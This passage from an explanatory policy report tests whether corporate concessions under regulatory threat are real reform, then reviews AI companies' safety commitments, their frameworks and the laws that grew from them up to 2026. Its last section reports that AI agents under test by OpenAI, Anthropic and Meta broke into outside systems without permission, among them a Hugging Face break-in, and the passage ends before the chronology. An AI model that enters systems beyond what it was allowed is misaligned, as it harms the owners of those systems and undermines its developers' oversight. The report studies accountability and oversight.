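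Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so their experiment cannot show which one mattered most. The regulator could also close a plant that broke the rules, and an honest auditor may achieve less if nobody has to act on the findings, as in the Responsibility Deal. *How commerce influences health and oral health* quotes two critics of the deal, who wrote that government leadership "counts for little in the absence of sanctions."

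BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) similarly argues that letting a government examine a product before release helps officials understand the risks, but that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation programs and so has an interest in promoting them, but the distinction is still useful.

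Regulators also influence whether companies police themselves as promised. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They tested when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance practices and results, and how this depended on what regulators were doing. They found that:

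- Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through.

Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's belief that it ought to comply. A company that promises to reform only because a regulator has threatened it may feel little obligation once the threat is gone. Their study was not a randomized experiment, so it is also possible that regulators make explicit threats mostly to companies that were unlikely to improve anyway.

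The finding about past records may be the most useful to an observer, because enforcement records are often public when a company makes its promise. It is also discouraging, because companies with bad records are the most likely to face calls for an inquiry. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

### 5. Does the firm's lobbying match its promise?

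A company can promise to behave well while trying to defeat a law that would require it to. Lyon, Delmas and colleagues argue in *CSR needs CPR* that a company's lobbying can affect the environment more than its own improvements do, yet most measures of corporate sustainability ignore lobbying. (The initials stand for corporate social responsibility and corporate political responsibility.) For example, a manufacturer might cut its emissions by a tenth while helping to defeat a rule that would have made a thousand other factories do the same.

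An observer can find a company's political positions in testimony, court filings and comments on proposed rules. Companies often leave unpopular positions to their trade associations, so an observer should check those too. American lobbying reports are less helpful, because companies name the bills they lobbied on but don't have to disclose which side they took. *CSR Needs CPR* adds that recent US court rulings make it easy for companies to hide their political activities.

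Donations are another clue. Ellison and Wolfram found tentative signs that drug companies in 1993 used price pledges and campaign contributions as substitutes. If they did, an observer who examined only the pledges would have missed part of the industry's political effort.

A company that opposes a bill resembling its own promise is not necessarily acting in bad faith. It may object because the bill is badly drafted or goes much further than the promise. Support can also be misleading, since a company may back a law mainly because it would hurt competitors.

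### 6. Does the change last after the threat recedes?

The observer first has to decide when the threat ended. For the drug companies, the date is fairly clear, because Congress shelved Clinton's health plan in September 1994. Ellison and Wolfram followed prices until 1996 and found little evidence that the companies under the most political pressure sped up their price increases after that. This counts in the companies' favor, especially since their trade association had described its proposed joint limit as temporary. But two years is a short time, and Ellison and Wolfram warn that lower prices could have reduced spending on research into new drugs.

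Companies often shrink programs without announcing it. Archived web pages can show whether a company has weakened the wording of a policy, and job listings or former employees may reveal that the team responsible for the policy no longer exists.

A program can also survive for years because it costs little and changes little. The tobacco industry's We Card signs were still in shops long after the Supreme Court struck down the FDA rule they were meant to head off. The test of reform is therefore whether the improvement in conduct has lasted, and the program's survival is only a rough guide to that.

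### 7. Do outcomes improve against a comparison group?

Numbers can improve for reasons unrelated to a promise. According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, US drug prices rose three times as fast as inflation in the 1980s and early 1990s, but by 1993 they were rising at almost exactly the rate of inflation. Political pressure may have caused the slowdown, but other changes in the industry could also have caused it.

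Ellison and Wolfram therefore compared companies by how exposed they were to government price controls. Companies that sold more drugs to elderly people were more exposed, because the government could have controlled prices through Medicare, its health insurance program for that group. In 1993, these companies were somewhat more likely than others to settle on the 4.2 percent increase. In 1992, before the pressure peaked, they had been less likely than others to keep to increases of about that size.

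Averages can hide differences among the companies that made a promise. In 1995 the US Department of Energy and representatives of the electric utilities set up the Climate Challenge program, which the industry hoped would preempt climate legislation. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) found no significant difference overall between the emission cuts of participants and non-participants. Early joiners cut their emissions more than non-participants did, but late joiners did no better than non-participants and had invested much less in environmental improvements than early joiners. The program had no penalties, so a late joiner could share the early joiners' reputation while spending little.

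An observer can also check whether a pledge counts progress made before it was announced. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2005, and the government signaled that it would not introduce an energy tax. Any reduction between 1990 and 1995 counted toward the target.

Observers often have no good comparison. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, which left no non-members to compare with members. Knai and colleagues had no suitable comparison group for the Responsibility Deal and no measurements from before it began, so they had to judge it partly by whether other research suggested that the promised actions would work.

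### What an observer can judge on the first day

If the company publishes the terms of a promise, an observer can see whether it addresses the complaint, what the company must spend or give up, who will check it, and what happens after a breach. The company's record of lobbying and obeying the law is at least partly public. An observer can also see at once what information the company has promised to release, but may need a year or more to learn whether the company releases all of it. It usually takes several years to judge whether the change lasts and whether outcomes improve, and longer if serious accidents are rare.

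Early answers can reveal that a promise is badly designed and give critics specific terms to demand, but they cannot show that conduct has changed. A government that must decide quickly could accept a promising concession for now, set a date to reconsider the inquiry, and list the evidence it expects to see by then.

### Why timing alone says little

A company that clearly timed an announcement for a hearing may still have acted in good faith, because sincere reformers also act when public attention peaks. A company proud of a change, for example, will want to announce it while reporters are listening. If sincere and insincere companies are equally likely to act at such moments, an observer cannot use the date to tell them apart. The date may help show that pressure led to the announcement, but pressure can produce a good reform.

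The Climate Challenge program supports this. The early joiners, who made real cuts, had faced more political pressure in their states than the late joiners. Pressure may not have caused the cuts, since the early joiners were also more visible and better connected to their trade association. But an observer who dismissed the utilities under the most pressure as insincere would have misjudged the ones that improved most.

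This study measured a different kind of pressure from the explicit threats in Short and Toffel's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A utility in a state with strong environmental politics is still largely free to decide whether to join a program and what to do in it, while an explicit threat of sanctions leaves much less freedom. A looming inquiry could resemble either kind of pressure, depending on how openly politicians tie their decision to a promise.

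### Combining the evidence with odds

An observer will usually have some evidence on each side. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how to combine it. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* gives it in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what an observer believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the concession were a deflection, divided by its probability if the concession were a reform. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of deflection, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

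Suppose that a company announces a safety program just before a hearing. An auditor whom the company pays checks the program and keeps the results secret. Several years later, the program is still in place. All the numbers in this table are invented to show the method:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of deflection to reform |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 |
| The announcement came just before a hearing | 1 | 1 to 1 |
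| A paid auditor reports in secret | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| The change persists | 1/3 | 2 to 3 |

Odds of 2 to 3 mean the chance of deflection is 2 in 5, or 40 percent. Persistence was stronger evidence of reform than the secret audit was of deflection.

The answer depends on the observer's starting odds. An observer who began at 3 to 1 in favor of deflection because the company had a poor record would end at 2 to 1 after seeing the same evidence, or a 67 percent chance of deflection. One who trusted the company and began at 1 to 3 would end at 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Observers can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether the company is deflecting.

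Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which they probably aren't here. A program that nobody can check is easy to keep going, so its survival is weaker evidence of reform when the audits are secret. Suppose that, with secret audits, a program is only 1.5 times as likely to persist under reform as under deflection, rather than three times. The ratio becomes 2/3, and the final odds become 4 to 3 in favor of deflection. The chance of deflection rises from 40 to 57 percent, which makes it more likely than reform.

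*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to using Bayesian analysis in case studies, cautions that researchers cannot unambiguously specify the probabilities it requires. A concession may also be partly reform and partly deflection, in which case it is better to assess each part separately. The method still helps expose weak arguments, because it makes people ask how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong.

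Political scientists also classify evidence by its strength, and an observer can use their categories without any numbers. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* describes a "straw in the wind" as suggestive but far from definitive evidence, and a "hoop test" as one that an explanation must pass to deserve serious consideration. The timing of an announcement is a straw in the wind at best. Addressing the disputed conduct is a hoop test for reform, because a change that leaves that conduct alone is not reform, however expensive or lasting it is.

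### How the historical cases score

The table applies the seven tests to the Australian banks' 2016 program, the tobacco industry's youth-smoking programs, Responsible Care, Meta's voluntary safety tools for teenagers, INPO and the video game ratings system. The scores are judgments, and some are close calls.

| Test | Banks | Tobacco | Chemicals | Social media | Nuclear | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
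| Addresses the complaint | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gives outsiders unfiltered information | Partly | No | No, but a law did | No | Partly, to the regulator | No, but the FTC did |
| Costly and hard to reverse | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Cheap, but hard to reverse |
| Independent checks with consequences | Weak | No | Weak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lobbying matches the promise | Mixed | No | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed |
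| Lasts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes beat a comparison group | No comparison | No benefit found | Accidents yes, pollution no | No comparison | No comparison | Better than films and music |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because some tests are more informative than others. The tobacco programs get a "yes" for lasting, but that matters little because they had no clear effect on teenage smoking.

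The clearest difference is in the row on independent checks, where only the nuclear and video game industries, the two with the best claim to reform, get a "yes." But the table cannot prove that checks caused the difference, because it covers only six cases, the scorer already knew how they had turned out, and some of the tests came from studying these same industries. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that checks matter, because it assigned them at random.

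In the chemical and video game industries, the best evidence of results came from the government, not the companies. A promise may therefore be easier to judge in an industry where a regulator already collects data, even if the promise is no better than those made elsewhere.

### The cases nobody hears about

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how common deflection is. They include only the deflections that somebody exposed, and the most successful ones may never be discovered. Lasting reforms can also go unnoticed, because journalists rarely report that a problem has stayed fixed.

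Publicized cases can mislead an observer about how often concessions are deflections. Suppose, for illustration, that companies make 100 concessions, half of them reforms and half deflections. Lawsuits and leaks expose 20 of the deflections, and researchers document 5 of the reforms. Of the 25 cases that people hear about, 80 percent are deflections. Someone who relied on these cases would start at odds of 4 to 1 in favor of deflection, when even odds would be correct. If exposure were rarer and companies were better at publicizing their reforms, the same person would overestimate reform instead. Nobody knows the real rates, which is one reason to try several starting odds.

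Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing which concessions to study before they know how each turned out. Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared utilities that joined one program with those that stayed out, and Knai and colleagues examined pledges across all four branches of the Responsibility Deal. Their findings are less dramatic than those in the tobacco documents. Some companies improved, but many others mostly did what they would have done anyway.

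Even this approach covers only public promises. If a minister drops plans for an inquiry after a private assurance from a company, there may be no announcement for researchers to find.

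## What have AI companies promised since 2023, and what have they kept?

Since July 2023, frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have made many public safety promises. These promises are written and dated, so researchers can partly check whether the companies kept them. The table lists the main promises up to the end of 2025.

| Date | Promise | Enforcement | Pressure at the time |
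|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments on testing, security and openness | None specified | Plans for AI rules, and an FTC investigation of OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks | None specified | Laws advancing in Europe and California |
| May 2024 | A safety committee at OpenAI | OpenAI's own board | Departures of senior safety researchers |
| September 2025 | Parental controls and age estimates for ChatGPT | None specified | A lawsuit, an FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing |
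| October 2025 | No more open-ended chats for minors on Character.AI | None specified | Lawsuits, the same FTC inquiry and a Senate bill |

The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so breaking a public promise carries some legal risk. But the agency would have to show that the promise misled people, which is hard when the wording is vague.

### The White House commitments

On July 13, 2023, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, partly over false statements that ChatGPT had made about people. Eight days later, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The investigation probably did not prompt the commitments, because the White House had been meeting AI executives since at least May.

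The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies agreed to have people attack their models to find dangerous flaws, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report problems, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies also promised to help people recognize AI-generated content, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

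Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The first version, from July, covered only models more powerful than any already on the market.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, which suggests that both sides saw them as a stopgap. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) said the administration was also moving "urgently on regulatory action". In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul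 Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. Congress has still not passed a general AI safety law, so the commitments have remained a stopgap for much longer than their wording implied.

### How well did companies keep them?

The most detailed answer comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Their method had four steps:

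1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats.
2. They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.
3. Two researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores.
4. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on a final score.

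The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. Only 17 percent fits the other figures. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 percent.

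The companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report problems, the next weakest area. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The highest average, 92 percent for labeling AI-generated content, is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got credit automatically. The companies that made them averaged 84 percent.

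A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. But every security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests the others could have disclosed more.

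The scoring could also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but each had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

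The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Early signers also did better in the electric utilities' Climate Challenge program. Part of the gap between the AI companies is probably because the commitments suited the later signers less well, since several of them do not mainly develop models and had fewer weights to protect.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

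At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarizes them as three expected outcomes: the companies would manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they did it. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

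On the same day, European governments gave final approval to the EU's AI Act, and the California Senate passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that the governor later vetoed. The summit's date had been set well in advance, so the timing was probably a coincidence, but companies were making promises while legislators were considering stricter alternatives.

At the summit before Seoul, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access by late April 2024. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves."

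Most of the leading companies published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. More companies also signed the commitments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, was still urging two original signers, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, to publish full frameworks (*AI Safety Index*, 2026).

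### OpenAI's safety committee

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The two leaders of that work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team and later told senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not a single team, although its original announcement had tied the computing power to the problem the team worked on.

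On May 28, less than two weeks after Leike left, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to review the company's safety practices. Nobody was close to opening a formal inquiry into those practices, so the committee was mainly a response to bad publicity and worried staff. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it would have to review.

The committee became stronger. In September 2024 Altman left it, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's authority, including the power to halt a release, a condition of allowing OpenAI to restructure its business. This let the two officials enforce a promise that the board could previously have withdrawn at any time.

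### Limits on teenagers' use of chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. On September 11 the FTC used its 6(b) powers to order seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children from chatbots that act as companions.

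On September 16, hours before Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI said it would also estimate users' ages, stop ChatGPT from flirting with teenagers or discussing suicide with them, and try to contact the parents of a teenager having suicidal thoughts.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced lawsuits from several families. On October 28 two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day the company said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. Its stated reasons included news reports and questions from regulators.

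Both companies largely did what they had announced. OpenAI released ChatGPT's parental controls in late September, Character.AI's ban took effect in November, and OpenAI began using age estimates widely in January 2026. Character.AI gave up more with the ban than it would have by adding a setting, although by its own account minors were fewer than a tenth of its users. But OpenAI's parental controls were easy to evade. A Washington Post columnist got around them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

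*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. About two weeks after they sued, OpenAI announced more protections for teenagers, listed on its *Safety* page.

### Late safety reports

Companies usually publish a *system card* or *model card* with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks remain. In 2025 three companies published theirs late or not at all:

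- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It said that the first release had been experimental. When 60 British politicians accused it that August of breaking the Seoul commitments, Google replied that it was keeping them.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card. It said that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one.
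- **xAI** published a draft safety framework in February and said that a revised one would follow within three months. It took about six. The company also released its Grok 4 model in July and published the model card in August.

These delays were short, and the reports appeared in two of the three cases. But a report published after millions of people have started using a model cannot inform the decision whether to release it. What the companies promised in their replies also depends on definitions. The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release," but it was free to decide which models counted as frontier models.

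In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed on its policy page that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses, which the company judged to pose minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse. Outsiders would probably not have learned about any of this if the company had not disclosed it.

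### How OpenAI and Google rewrote their frameworks

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk," but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with adequate safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under the new version, OpenAI labels a model by its capabilities and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

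A clause about competitors loosened the promise more clearly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The company would judge all of this itself, since an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

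OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also narrowed to three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, which the company said it would handle through usage rules and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI promised reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' capabilities, and required safeguards during development for models that reached the highest level, "Critical."

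Google moved in the opposite direction on persuasion in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It also extended its safety reviews to some models that only its employees use. The company credited these changes to new research and to lessons from applying earlier versions of the framework.

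In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, so it would start managing some risks before they became severe, and raised its recommended security against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), called the update a meaningful improvement. It also noted that the framework does not explain who can block a release, and that Google promises to consult outsiders only "as needed."

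### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model gained a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place or pause development and deployment.

On February 24, 2026, the company replaced it with a version that removed the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, identify several other changes:

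- **Security.** Protection of model weights against theft by hostile governments became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to provide it alone.
- **AI research.** The old policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, and crossing it required a written case that the risks were acceptable. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold.
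- **Reporting.** Anthropic now promises an overall risk report every three to six months, including on some unreleased models, and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.
- **Competitors.** It promises a significant effort to match a rival's stronger protections if the cost is similar.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did not persuade anybody else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some planned safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

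Anthropic's most important argument is that if it paused and its rivals did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but nearly any company could use the same argument to excuse itself from an expensive promise. Anthropic is also describing a free-rider problem, and the usual remedy for that is a law. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

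They were unhappy about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They argue that a company that expects to break a promise does better to say so, and that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. On February 10, the company had said that ruling out the junior-researcher threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult," and two weeks later it dropped the threshold.

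How much was lost depends on how firm the promise was. A footnote had always let Anthropic relax its rules in some circumstances, narrowly at first and more broadly from October 2024. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. People who accepted the company's other decisions because of those assurances had some reason to feel misled.

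The new version did not weaken any safeguards already in place. An earlier revision is harder to defend. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next models by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the company had to guard against. Eight days later, it announced that it had put the standard into effect. Anthropic called the narrowing a minor revision. Later changes have mostly tightened the policy. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

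### A framework put to the test

In August 2026 OpenAI's framework required the company to slow work on a valuable model. On August 7 OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased model, Astra, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level.

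OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models. The company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's pause is the best evidence so far that a voluntary framework can lead a company to do something expensive. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and might have paused without any framework. Outsiders also had to rely on the company's account of what it had stopped and when it was safe to resume.

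OpenAI's commitment to the framework was uncertain in other ways. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. It also reported that Anthropic, which no longer promised to pause, said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

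### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, and the institute averaged their grades. The indicators cover safety practices in general as well as promises.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
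|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The index added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, so the change since winter is only a rough guide. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. All four had also moved away from earlier bans on military uses.

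Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add their own safeguards. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, in which the others could supply additional evidence.

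These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks. The institute also observed that when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, they made it conditional on others pausing too. OpenAI did pause unilaterally in August, after the institute had collected its evidence.

### Which promises became law?

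Several of the promises have become legal duties, at least in part. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its rules to large developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Meta refused to sign it, but the Act's duties apply to providers whether or not they sign.

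| Promise | California and New York | European Union, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Give it to regulators and follow it |
| Report on new models | Publish a report at release | Send a report to regulators |
| Report serious incidents | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
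| Protect model weights | Describe the protections | Provide adequate protection |
| Use outside testers | Disclose their role | Usually required |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Not required | Required |

California also wrote some of the promises about teenagers into law. A separate law, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. At the federal level, companies have still made only voluntary commitments, including the accord they signed in September 2026.

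California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier AI company, while the EU can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. But even where the fine is small, a state attorney general can now take a company to court for publishing a safety report six weeks late.

Anthropic says that frameworks like its own helped inform all three sets of rules, and Williams and Freund agree. To that extent, the promises prepared the way for laws. The laws also share a weakness with the promises. SB 53 makes a company follow its framework but lets the company write it, and revise it if the company publishes its reasons for any important change.

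Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework for legal purposes, while Google has kept a single one. OpenAI (2026) explains that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, while the new document shows how the company complies. Keeping the two separate probably makes it easier to drop the extra promises without breaking the law. The legal documents can also restore something that a company had removed. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU's code lists for companies to assess.

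## What did AI companies concede in 2026, and what inquiries did they face?

Until 2026, frontier AI companies mostly made promises about dangers that had not yet occurred. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models they were testing had entered outside systems without permission. Members of Congress called for investigations, and the companies slowed some of their work and made new promises.

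| Date in 2026 | Companies and the White House | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their agents | |
| August | OpenAI slows work on a new model and publishes an account of its break-in. The White House finishes its review framework but does not publish it | 51 House Democrats ask for hearings |
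| September 9 | | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Senator Ted Cruz blocks an AI safety bill |
| September 30 | | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |
| October 15 | A White House task force adopts its charter | |
| November 3 | | Democrats win both houses |
| December 3 | The six companies agree to deadlines | |

### The June order and its unpublished framework

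The year's first voluntary arrangement came on June 2, before the break-ins became public, when President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." According to CGTN (2026), the order grew out of concern about Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals.

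The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* described this as a return to a policy Trump had ended. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he had revoked an order by President Biden that placed requirements on developers. The new order relied on cooperation instead. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals.

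Companies helped shape the terms. CGTN reported that an early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, that technology companies had pushed for 14, and that the final order allowed 30. The government therefore gave up 60 of the 76 days between the two positions, although both sides may have started with numbers they expected to abandon. Google's head of public affairs, Kent Walker, called the order an "important step forward."

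The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In early November the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the framework covers, what officials test for, or what happens when they find a problem, so they cannot judge how much is involved when a company says it is cooperating with the review.

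The government also had stronger tools than the framework. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic restored them on July 1. A company aware of this may cooperate with a voluntary review because refusing looks risky, so its cooperation is only partly a concession.

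### How AI agents entered outside systems

The best-documented break-in began during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, drew this chronology from the account that OpenAI published on August 26:

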